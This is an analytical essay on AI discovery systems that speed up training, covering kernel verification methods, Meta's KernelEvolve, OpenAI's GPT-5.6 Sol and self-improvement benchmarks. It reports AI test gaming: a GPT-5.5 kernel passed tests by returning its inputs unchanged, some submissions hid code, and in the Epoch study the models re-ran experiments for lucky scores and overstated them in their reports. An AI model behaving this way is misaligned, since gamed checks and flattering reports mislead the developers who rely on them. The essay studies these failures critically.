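**Random comparison with a reference.** The evaluator runs the candidate and a trusted reference program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. This catches most ordinary bugs, but the result depends on the inputs and the tolerance. One KernelBench task asked GPT-5.5 for a kernel that computes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned them unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues caught this by multiplying the inputs by −1. A tolerance that is too strict can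 reject correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen saw a correct textbook kernel fail because its rounding differed from the reference's. For Lange and colleagues, compiling and testing took at least a minute per kernel, and a whole search took less than two hours on four GPUs.

**Held-out shapes.** Lange and colleagues tested their finished kernels on input shapes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed, but one for a more complex block kept its advantage. These extra tests take little compute, but they would have missed the ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged at the tested shape and computed the right answer at all others. The evaluator therefore also has to vary the input values at the original shape.

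**A short training run.** Engineers can train a small model twice, with the old kernel and the new one, and compare the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. This is the first check that covers the backward pass and the speed of the full program. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does something similar for finished models, putting each kernel into real software and measuring response time and accuracy. Training loss is noisy, however, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a small error is easily diluted among millions of operations. They compare runs bit by bit instead, but a correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order would also change some bits. A short run may take hours or days and still miss a fault that appears only after weeks or on thousands of chips.

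**Human review.** An expert can recognise a trick that no test was designed to catch. KernelBench's creators recommend inspecting every high-scoring kernel, and Nvidia has a person review any kernel that is to become a new baseline. Language models can help by shortlisting suspicious kernels. Zhang and colleagues had two models read 453 kernels that had passed the stricter tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same 6, and the researchers confirmed 4 as exploits. Reviewers are less good at spotting small rounding errors, and some submissions to Nvidia's benchmark hid machine code inside text strings, where a reader could not follow it. Review also takes up the time of scarce experts, which the discovery system is supposed to save.

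**Staged deployment.** A developer can use the kernel first in small experiments, then in medium-sized runs, and only then in the training of a flagship model. Each stage tests the kernel on more shapes and more chips, and a failure in the early stages would do less damage. This is probably the slowest check, because each stage lasts as long as its runs. The delay matters most around the start of a large run. If the kernel is ready a week late, the developer must either wait for the next model, which may be months away, or replace the old kernel partway through the run, when a fault would put more finished work at risk.

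**Measurement after deployment.** Only the real training run shows how much time the kernel saves there. Google measured its scheduling function after deployment, but has not said whether it did the same for the Gemini kernel. The measurement adds no delay and can reveal that a gain has vanished in the full program. If engineers change several things at once, the result is harder to interpret unless they switch the new kernel off for a few steps and time the difference. By then the model has trained on the kernel's results, so if they were wrong, the developer has to go back to weights saved before the kernel was introduced and repeat the training from there.

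## Other systems that have worked on the training of their own models

Meta and OpenAI also use language models to speed up the computing behind their own AI, and both have described the results in some detail. Meta's system works mainly on models that rank advertisements. OpenAI has measured savings in running its models, not in training them. The important details in each case are which model did the optimising, what it optimised, which model the company trained with the result, and whether the company then used that model in the system.

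### Meta's KernelEvolve

KernelEvolve writes kernels for the models that select the ads, videos and posts people see on Facebook and Instagram. According to *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by the Meta team that built the system, the company often has more than 1,500 such models in use for ads alone and runs them hundreds of trillions of times a day. The models run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own chip, MTIA.

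A kernel written for one of these chips usually needs rewriting for the others, because each has its own memory layout and programming tools. An expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one kind of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months. Meta's ranking models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data. Optimising 200 kernels for each of three kinds of chip would therefore take one expert about 23 to 92 years. KernelEvolve cuts the time to optimise a kernel from weeks to hours.

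Some of the benefit comes from having a kernel at all. If a chip has no kernel for one of the preparation steps, Meta may have to run that step on separate ordinary processors and send the data back and forth. For one model on MTIA, this increased the time within which 99% of requests finished from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the limit of about 100 for showing an advertisement. A single missing kernel can therefore keep a model off a new chip, even if the operation takes very little computation.

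### The search over kernel versions

KernelEvolve keeps every version of a kernel as a node in a graph, which starts from a specification or a working baseline. An arrow from one version to another means that the language model produced the second by editing the first. In each round, the harness selects one or more versions, the language model rewrites them, and the evaluator scores the results.

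The score is the running time of PyTorch's compiled code divided by the running time of the new kernel. If the compiled code takes 5 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the score is 2.5. A kernel that fails to compile, crashes or gives wrong results scores 0, so a fast wrong kernel never outscores a slow correct one, provided that the correctness test works. Compiled PyTorch is usually harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch, because the compiler has already merged and tuned many operations.

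Meta's engineers can choose between three ways of selecting versions. Greedy search always continues from the best version so far, which gives quick results but can get stuck. Evolutionary search works much as it does in AlphaEvolve. Monte Carlo tree search favours good versions but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In the standard formula, a version's priority is

*q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

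where *q* is the average score of the attempts that built on it, *n* is the number of those attempts, *N* is the number of attempts overall, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *c* is 1, and the search has built on version A 20 times with an average score of 2.5 and on version B twice with an average of 2.0. A's priority is 2.89 and B's is 3.24, so the search tries B next. It stops when it runs out of time, reaches a target score or no longer makes progress.

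Earlier agents of this kind often had separate, fixed prompts for drafting, debugging and improving code. A fixed debugging prompt gives the model the same instructions whether an error comes from the algorithm, the way the kernel reads memory or a peculiarity of the chip. KernelEvolve instead builds a new prompt each time from error messages, timing data, earlier attempts and notes about the hardware. Meta's team made this change because previous research had found that such fixed operations limited agents' performance more than their search method did.

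The notes matter most for MTIA, Meta's proprietary chip, because the language models' training data contains no code for it. The models can write MTIA kernels only because the harness looks up the chip's rules and examples in a knowledge base that engineers maintain. So when KernelEvolve gets better at writing these kernels, the reason may be better notes rather than a better base model.

Meta can run KernelEvolve on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, or on its own Llama and CWM, a model for code. With these models, *KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. The system also wrote correct kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. Other researchers have shown that KernelBench's tests can pass incorrect kernels, so the perfect result on that benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta also runs KernelEvolve continuously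 in production, which is a harder test.

### What KernelEvolve made faster

The speedups range from 1.25 to 17 times and cover many kinds of work:

| Operation | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Backward pass of RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's values, on MTIA | 17× |
| Shortening records of users' past actions | 9.8× |
| One-dimensional convolution in a convolutional transformer | 6.5× |
| Attention in Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6× |
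| Combining features in WuKong, a ranking model | 4.0× |
| Searching an index for items to rank | 1.25× |

KernelEvolve's much better numbers are not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's 23%, because they were measured against PyTorch rather than a heuristic that Google's experts had tuned. Meta's team calls KernelEvolve's performance "competitive" with kernels that experts wrote by hand. The main gain over experts is therefore in development time, since KernelEvolve can produce in hours kernels that take them weeks.

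As with the Gemini kernel, the time saved across a whole model depends on the operation's share of the running time. The 17-fold speedup would save 4.7% of the total if the operation took 5% of the time, while a 1.25-fold speedup would save 8% if the operation took 40%.

Meta uses KernelEvolve for both training and running its recommendation models. A recommendation model uses data about a person and an item to calculate a score, such as the chance that the person will click. It cannot write code, so it cannot replace Claude or Llama in the next search. As with Klarna's transformer, the speedup therefore does not directly help train the models that run the search. Meta could use the savings to train better language models, but it could also use its advertising revenue for that.

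Two of the results come closer to speeding up the training of the system's own underlying model. The 17-fold speedup is for the backward pass of RMSNorm, which is used only in training, and the Llama models also use RMSNorm. But the kernel is specific to MTIA, so it would speed up Llama's training only if Meta trained Llama on that chip. The paper describes MTIA's on-chip memory as designed for running recommendation models.

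The other relevant result is the faster attention in Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama is also one of the models that can drive KernelEvolve. The paper counts this as an inference speedup. If Meta ran the search on a version of Llama with the faster kernel, the model would generate proposals faster, but they would be no better because its weights would be the same. When Claude or GPT-5 writes the kernels, the savings stay with Meta and don't speed up the model doing the search.

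### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own training

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a new model for its coding agent Codex, and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) are of debugging, analysis and day-to-day operations, and none includes a measured saving in training.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the model's training run. The agent tracked patterns throughout training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that let researchers see how the model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. For engineers, it found errors in how the harness presented context to the model and helped explain why the system was not reusing enough of its stored computation. During the launch, it adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic changed.

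During early testing of GPT-5.3-Codex, one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased or annoyed replies and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. A data scientist also worked on the test data with Codex, which summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

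The only figure for computing speed in OpenAI's announcement is that GPT-5.3-Codex ran 25% faster for Codex users, which OpenAI attributes to improvements in its infrastructure and in the software that runs its models. Codex may have contributed to those improvements, but OpenAI does not say so in the announcement. OpenAI also describes a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams but gives no number.

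The lack of a figure for the time Codex saved doesn't mean that it saved little. In a 100-day training run, preventing a one-day stoppage saves 1% of the time, as much as AlphaEvolve's kernel saved for Gemini. The saving from a faster kernel is much easier to measure, because engineers can time the old and new versions on the same inputs. To measure what Codex saved by finding a fault, they would have to know how long people would have taken to find it. OpenAI could compare the time lost to faults in runs with and without Codex, though the runs would differ in other ways too.

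OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions, and the finished model also helped with the launch. The benefit came during the development of a single model, whereas Google's researchers expected a faster kernel to take months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve. However, several of OpenAI's examples mention only "Codex", which may at times have been running on an older model.

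OpenAI has identified the model that returned, which Google has not done for AlphaEvolve. But OpenAI has not described a discovery by GPT-5.3-Codex that made the model's training cheaper, and on this point the evidence for AlphaEvolve is stronger. Codex also worked less like a discovery system in most of these examples, since people judged its suggestions and no automatic test selected among thousands of candidates.

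### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of inference

By July 2026, OpenAI had figures on how a model had improved its own efficiency. The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the flagship, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how Sol, working through Codex, reduced the cost of running the models.

Sol autonomously rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses in production. The kernels are written in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages that OpenAI maintains and had trained GPT-5.6 to write well. Sol also looked for computation that the system could do in advance, run in parallel or skip. The rewritten kernels, together with what OpenAI calls "broader kernel advancements" from Sol, reduced the total cost of serving the models by 20%. OpenAI invested in verification tools, such as the openly available FpSan,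 to help check Sol's kernels for errors.

OpenAI gives no figures for two other improvements. Sol analysed the flow of users' requests, found places where some chips had too much work and others too little, and tested new ways to distribute the requests. OpenAI says that this "dramatically reduced" its costs. Sol also tuned settings such as how many requests a chip handles together. The best settings depend on the length of the prompts and answers, among other things, and there had been too many combinations to test, so engineers had relied on broad heuristics. Sol worked out settings for each kind of workload, whereas AlphaEvolve addressed a similar problem with tile sizes by searching for a better heuristic.

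The most unusual part of the project involves Sol's draft model. A language model normally needs one full pass through its network for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The main model keeps the predicted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

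If the draft model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

With an 88% chance, the average is 3.94, which is 17% higher. A modest improvement in the draft model can therefore noticeably speed up the main model, as long as the draft model still takes little compute to run.

Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then started training the draft model and monitored the run, intervening when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

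Here Sol did improve the training of another model it depends on. The draft model was deployed alongside Sol, so Sol's next round of research benefits if Codex runs on the same system. But Sol still checks every token, and in the usual form of speculative decoding this check leaves the quality of the answers unchanged, so Sol writes code faster but not better. The new draft model also does not make the next main model cheaper to train.

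Cheaper inference allows a search to generate more proposals on the same budget. With serving costs down by 20%, the same money buys 25% more tokens. The number of proposals grows by less, because running the evaluator also costs money. If the language model and the evaluator each account for half the cost of a search, the total falls by 10%, and the same budget covers about 11% more proposals.

Cheaper inference may also reduce training costs. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, so a good part of the computation goes into writing the answers. If OpenAI uses Sol's faster kernels and draft model for this, its next model will cost less to train. OpenAI mentions no such use in its account and gives no figure for savings in training.

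### When Sol trained Luna

OpenAI also had Sol do part of the training of Luna, the smallest of the three models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a short, "fairly underspecified" prompt was enough. Sol found the training configurations, selected the GPUs and ran the script for post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Jason Liu of OpenAI later clarified that Sol had not come up with everything itself.

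Having AI run a training job saves engineers' time but does not reduce the computation the job needs. Luna is also a different model from the one that did the work. The system would have helped train one of its own underlying models if Luna then wrote proposals for it, as Gemini Flash supplies quick ideas to AlphaEvolve alongside Gemini Pro. Luna would suit that role because it costs 80% less than Sol, but there is no sign that OpenAI uses it this way.

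The Decoder also reports that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a new internal benchmark of self-improvement ability. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, OpenAI nevertheless concluded that none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Neither the benchmark nor the threshold measures how much computation Sol has saved in a real training run.

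### Tests of training speed

Anthropic's system cards include a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Success shows that Claude can find such speedups, but Claude's own training becomes faster only if Anthropic's engineers put similar speedups into its training code. That code is probably much harder to improve because experts have already spent a long time on it. The size of a speedup depends heavily on what it is measured against. GPT-5.5's KernelBench kernels, for example, lost their average lead over PyTorch when they were compared with a stronger baseline and tested more strictly.

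*JAXBench* (Janapa Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 tasks for writing TPU kernels. Of these, 33 are adapted from KernelBench and 17 are labelled "production" operators. That label can mislead. The 17 operators come from models in MaxText, a public library, including Meta's Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Real models use them, but a faster kernel for one of them may have nothing to do with Gemini. Eight of the 17 come with kernels that people have already optimised by hand, which makes them better tests of whether a system can beat an expert.

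DuoDiscover, a Google system, had a reported 2.68-fold speedup over production TPU kernels in October 2026. If those kernels help to train Gemini, DuoDiscover could save more training time than AlphaEvolve did. For a kernel that takes 5% of the training time, a 2.68-fold speedup would shorten training by about 3%. If the kernels come from a public library, as in JAXBench, the direct saving for Gemini could be zero. The reported figure is consistent with both possibilities, so it does not establish that DuoDiscover has sped up Gemini's training.

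### The cases side by side

| Case | Model that did the work | What it improved | Model trained with the result | Did that model return to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Choice of tile sizes | Gemini; version not public | Very likely, but not confirmed |
| KernelEvolve | Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Llama or CWM | Kernels, mostly for ranking and recommendation | Recommendation models | No, they cannot write code |
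| GPT-5.3-Codex | Its own early versions, perhaps also older models | Debugging, operations and harness; any training saving is not public | Later versions of GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost of inference, down 20% | None reported | No new model, but Sol costs less to run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's draft model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Design and training of the draft model | The draft model | Yes, as a helper to Sol |
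| Post-training of Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Engineers' time | GPT-5.6 Luna | No sign of it |

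## Whether a better base model makes a better discovery system

A faster kernel makes a training run cheaper, but the next search benefits only if the developer uses the savings to train a better model and that model proposes better programs. Published comparisons mostly support the idea that better models search better, but the size of the benefit varies greatly with the harness, the difficulty of the task and the room for improvement left by earlier searches.

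### AlphaEvolve with only a small model

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on AlphaEvolve, removing or replacing one part at a time. In one ablation, they replaced the usual mixture of a small and a large language model with a single small one. The test problem was tensor decomposition, which had led to the 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices. Any such method for multiplying matrices corresponds to a way of writing a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, as a sum of simple terms. Each term requires one multiplication, so a shorter sum gives a faster method.

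The team ran each version three times with different random seeds and plotted the average score against the share of the compute budget used. The full system did better than the version with only the small model. Novikov and colleagues call the difference significant, but they show it only as curves and don't name the small model. They also write that AlphaEvolve performs "increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves", but two settings are weak evidence for such a general claim.

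The ablation has other limits as evidence for the loop. AlphaEvolve uses two models partly to get more varied proposals, so the small model may have done worse partly because it worked alone. The test also compares model sizes, whereas the loop depends on successive generations, and a Gemini model trained with 1% more compute would differ from its predecessor far less than a large model differs from a small one. The problem also comes from mathematics rather than kernel engineering, although it resembles AI training because AlphaEvolve was improving a program that finds decompositions much as a neural network learns. Over 15 successive edits, it changed the program's optimiser, starting values and loss function.

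FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, got no benefit from larger models, according to the white paper. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines from prompts that contained little except earlier solutions, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and gives its models much fuller prompts. A larger model probably couldn't use much of its extra knowledge in FunSearch, and the quality of each proposal probably mattered less because FunSearch selected from millions. If so, putting a better model into an old harness may not help until someone improves the harness too.

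### Different models in the same harness

CodeEvolve is an openly available system modelled on AlphaEvolve. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ran it on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, using either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro or Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model from Alibaba. Gemini found the better solution to five problems and Qwen to four. The best runs cost about $514 in total with Gemini and $110 with Qwen.

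The runs did not have equal budgets, so the near-tie doesn't mean that the models' proposals were equally good. On one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, both models beat AlphaEvolve's published result, but Gemini needed about 400 calls and $35, while Qwen needed about 900 calls and $6. Needing fewer calls matters more when each proposal takes more resources to evaluate. A circle packing takes little compute to check, whereas every kernel proposal has to run on a real chip.

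Assumpção and colleagues tried four more models on a similar problem with 32 circles, where the score is the sum of the radii. The averages over three runs ranged from 2.931 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 2.939 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about 0.2%. Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all reached the same best score, 2.93957, as did gpt-oss-20b after 50 extra rounds. That score may be close to the maximum, in which case even a much better model could not score noticeably higher. Changing the harness made a much larger difference. With Qwen as the base model, the average was 2.938 in CodeEvolve but only 2.532 in ShinkaEvolve, another open system.

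The harness matters just as much for kernels. In *K-Search*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro in three harnesses to write four kinds of kernel for running language models. They ran each harness three times, with up to 120 kernels tested per run. A score of 100 meant matching FlashInfer, a library of kernels optimised by experienced engineers. The average scores were 25.4 for ShinkaEvolve, 26.7 for OpenEvolve and 56.1 for the team's own K-Search.

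In K-Search, Gemini keeps a tree of planned optimisations and gives each a priority. It tries to implement the most promising plan until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement, then revises the tree based on the results. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve choose among finished programs, so they can lose a good idea because the first attempt at it contained a trivial error. The same base model did twice as well when the harness used its ability to plan. But K-Search's kernels were on average only about half as fast as the experts'.

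Du, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Smith*, made the opposite comparison, running different models in one harness for 40 rounds each. They measured average speedups over ordinary PyTorch on KernelBench, counting any kernel slower than PyTorch as zero:

| Base model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.86 | 3.96 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.46 | 4.78 | 1.26 | 2.83 |
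| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.14 | 5.83 | 2.02 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2.30 | 6.89 | 1.14 | 3.44 |
| Kernel-Smith-235B-RL | 2.30 | 7.77 | 1.02 | 3.70 |

The choice of model mattered most on the hard tasks. Claude's average speedup was 15% higher than Qwen's on the easy tasks, 47% higher on the medium ones and 2.7 times as high on the hard ones. A test of mostly easy tasks would therefore understate how much a better base model can help.

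The speedups look more impressive than they are because they are measured against ordinary PyTorch, a much weaker baseline than FlashInfer. Du and colleagues timed each kernel many times but don't report how much the results would vary if they repeated the searches. They also give identical figures in every column for two other models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake. This possible error matters because Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 were the only two generations of one model family in the comparison.

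### From one generation to the next

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* does compare generations, on a task much like the one in the loop. The company had 18 models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Each model worked alone as an agent on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, without internet access. For three developers, the results include an older and a newer model in the same harness with the same time limit:

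| Harness | Older model: steps after 24 hours | Newer model: steps after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8: 3,180 | Opus 5: 3,045 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5: 3,234 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3,160 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K2.7: 3,240 | Kimi K3: 3,135 |

In each pair, the newer model eliminated more than twice as many steps as the older one. This is the best evidence here that a new generation is better at making training more efficient, but the results are noisy. Prime Intellect usually made at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. One possible exception to the pattern is GLM 5.3, which never beat the starting method, whereas GLM 5.2 got down to 3,150 steps, although the two used different harnesses. Reducing the number of steps also saves compute only if each step doesn't take correspondingly longer.

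The models mostly found the same ideas, none fundamentally new. The better ones ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests with different random seeds, and after each improvement they checked whether earlier changes still helped. Weaker models gave up on good ideas after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced. In AlphaEvolve, the harness and the evaluator make many of these decisions, so a better base model may have fewer chances to use this skill.

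Kimi K3 also did about equally well in two harnesses, reaching 3,135 steps after a day in one and 3,125 in the other. By contrast, a new harness doubled the score in K-Search. The harness may matter less when the model plans its own experiments than when it only supplies the next piece of code.

None of this shows how much AlphaEvolve's kernel improves AlphaEvolve. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 presumably differ by far more than a 1% saving in training time could explain.

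### When the newer model already knows the answer

A newer model can also do better simply because its training data include the solution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, encountered this problem in a test for the research group Epoch AI. They asked models to invent a post-training method and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

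On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded changes that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

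By the time Owen and Bye were finishing their write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by building on a partial version of SDPO, without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original SDPO result, so implementing even a known method is evidently still difficult for these models.

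Astra's advantage over Sol doesn't measure how much better Astra is at discovery, because Astra could partly recall from its training data a method that Sol had to find. The gap in their scores combines better reasoning, better programming and a later training-data cut-off, and the test cannot separate them. Recalling a published method is still useful to a developer who isn't already using it. But if people invented the method, the benefit comes from their independent progress rather than from an earlier discovery by the system.

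Prime Intellect's comparison may have the same problem. The records for its training task are public, the winning changes resembled published methods, and cutting off the internet does not remove what a model has already learned. A later Gemini's training data could likewise include descriptions of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, and the model might reproduce the tiling heuristic at once if that data also included Google's own code. A fair comparison needs a problem whose solution is newer than every model's training data. Each such problem is useful only briefly, because the next models may train on its solution.

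The models also rank differently in the two tests. Fable 5 did best in Prime Intellect's, getting down to 2,726 steps, but did worse than Sol in Epoch's. The ranking of base models may depend on the kind of search.

### Training on successful searches

A discovery system can improve its base model even if it saves no compute, because each search produces many scored programs and a developer can train the next model on the edits that worked. Novikov and colleagues proposed doing something similar with Gemini by distilling AlphaEvolve's results into later models.

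Du and colleagues built Kernel-Smith this way. They collected 59,000 pieces of PyTorch code from public repositories and had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale search for faster versions. They split each search into single edits, so each training example was a prompt from the search and the kernel the model wrote in response. For first drafts, which translate PyTorch code into Triton, they kept every correct answer. For later edits, they kept only correct kernels that were faster than the baseline. This left more than 200,000 examples for the new model to imitate.

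The next stage was reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro ran 40-round searches on tasks that experts had cleaned up, and the team selected the most successful steps. The new model received the prompt from one of these steps and wrote eight kernels. The reward for each was its speedup over the kernel the model was asked to improve. If the old kernel took 4 milliseconds and the new one took 2, the reward was 2.

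How much the model learned depended on which steps the team trained it on. When the team used every step, the rewards rose but the model learned little, because prompts from late in a search contained fast kernels that the model could memorise. Training on first steps alone was too easy and mostly taught translation. Training on the best steps worked well because the model had to improve a kernel that was already fairly fast, as it would in a real search.

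The resulting model, Kernel-Smith-235B-RL, had an average speedup of 3.70, higher than both of its teachers in the same harness. It could surpass them because the training data left out their failures. Its lead comes from the medium tasks, however, and on the hard ones its speedup was lower than either teacher's. Du and colleagues don't name the model they started from. If it was Qwen3-235B, which is the same size, the training raised the average speedup by 68%, from 2.20 to 3.70.

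Kernel-Smith learned from other models' searches. To close the loop, the trained model would still have to run new searches and supply the data for its successor. Some systems learn from their own proposals while working on a single problem. According to figures collected by Assumpção and colleagues, one of these systems, ThetaEvolve, used a model with only 8 billion parameters and slightly beat AlphaEvolve on a problem about step functions. CodeEvolve did worse on that problem with both Qwen and Gemini, whose weights stayed fixed.

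Learning of this kind can take many attempts. In a public kernel-writing contest, TTT-Discover trained gpt-oss-20b on its own attempts and produced a kernel that ran in 1,161 microseconds after 25,600 proposals. K-Search reached 1,030 microseconds without training, after 300 proposals from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The harnesses also differed, but the stronger base models may well have made much of the extra search unnecessary.

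A faster kernel saves compute in every training run that uses it, and the developer can use the saved compute for any part of training. But this improves the next model's proposals only indirectly. Training the model on the system's search results improves its proposals directly, though perhaps only for similar tasks, and requires extra compute.

If the evaluator accepts a false speedup, a compute-saving loop gains nothing, but a model trained on the result may learn to produce more false speedups. Du and colleagues found that strong commercial models sometimes passed every check with changes of little practical value, such as rewriting a simple addition in Triton. A developer would have to remove such examples before training.

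Kernel-Smith also shows that the direct savings can be small. One of its kernels, now part of the LMDeploy software for running language models, was 1.36 times as fast as the code it replaced, but increased the output of DeepSeek-V3.2 by only about 2% to 3%. A team that ran its next searches on that model with LMDeploy would save a little on each, whereas training on earlier searches seems to have made the proposals much better.

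### When the easy gains are gone

A better discovery system may still find less than its predecessor, because the predecessor has already found the largest gains. In CodeEvolve's work on packing 32 circles, edits aimed at refining a program improved it 74% of the time when it was in the weakest quarter of programs, but only 13% of the time when it was in the strongest quarter. Broader, exploratory edits succeeded 42% of the time on the weakest quarter and never on the strongest. The model was the same throughout, so the success rates fell because fewer improvements remained.

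Fable 5's run for Prime Intellect slowed down in the same way. It eliminated 280 training steps on the first day, then took almost eight more days to eliminate another 284. A stronger model that started where Fable 5 stopped could easily look worse than Fable 5 did on the first day.

A second discovery as good as the first would save less of Gemini's training time. If the 23% improvement to the kernel was a reduction in running time, the kernel now takes up only about 3.4% of training time, and another 23% reduction would save only 0.8%. To save a further 1%, the next AlphaEvolve would have to cut the kernel's running time by about 30%, starting from already improved code.

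The right starting kernel for a comparison depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. To find out whether the new system searches better, researchers should give both versions the old, unimproved kernel. To find out how much the loop will save next time, they should start from the current kernel, because the 1% already saved cannot be saved again. A system could do better on the first test and still deliver a smaller saving on the second. The second test matters for the loop gain, which is the further saving per unit of saving already made.

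However, each generation of chips changes which kernels are fast, and each new model architecture brings operations that nobody has optimised yet. Better systems can also attempt work that earlier ones could not. For example, AlphaEvolve can work on whole programs, rather than the short functions FunSearch handled. The gains could therefore continue even as individual kernels approach their limits, but they would depend partly on how often people introduce new chips and architectures.

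## How large the feedback is

The faster kernel saved 1% in Gemini's training, but Google has not published how much that saving improved AlphaEvolve. A rough calculation from public figures gives a very small feedback for this one kernel, even though it relies on several assumptions, most of which make the estimate larger. The feedback would be much larger for a system that found big savings in every generation, or for a company whose AI systems help with all of its research.

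### What one kernel can save

Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a program. If the part takes up a share *p* of the running time and becomes *k* times as fast, the program's total running time falls by

*p*(1 − 1/*k*)

If AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup means the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. If the whole 1% saving in Gemini's training time came from this kernel, the kernel must have taken up 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of the training time before the speedup.

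Training time would have fallen by 2.7% if the kernel had run at twice its original speed, by 4.8% at ten times that speed, and by only 5.3% if the kernel had taken no time at all.

The practical limit is lower, because a chip can perform only a fixed number of operations per second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel running at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed. If the Gemini kernel started at that level, AlphaEvolve has already achieved more than a third of the possible reduction in its running time.

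Cunningham and colleagues include the same limit in their model of AI progress. If AI improves only one of two necessary processes, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, because the other process takes up a growing share of the total cost. To sustain the speedup, a discovery system therefore has to keep moving on to new parts of the training process.

### From 1% to days of progress

Developers keep increasing the compute they use for training, so one way to judge a saving is to ask how long that growth would take to match it. Assume that training compute grows fourfold a year. A 1% cut in training time multiplies effective compute by 1/0.99, which is worth

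365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 4 = 2.6 days

where ln is the natural logarithm. AlphaEvolve's kernel therefore gave Google the equivalent of less than three days' growth in compute.

Fourfold is now a low estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The faster compute grows, the less a 1% saving is worth:

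| Assumed growth per year | Basis | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 4.0 days |
| 4× | Training compute, low estimate | 2.6 days |
| 5× | Training compute, central estimate | 2.3 days |
| 6× | Training compute, high estimate | 2.0 days |
| 15× | Fivefold growth in compute and threefold better algorithms | 1.4 days |

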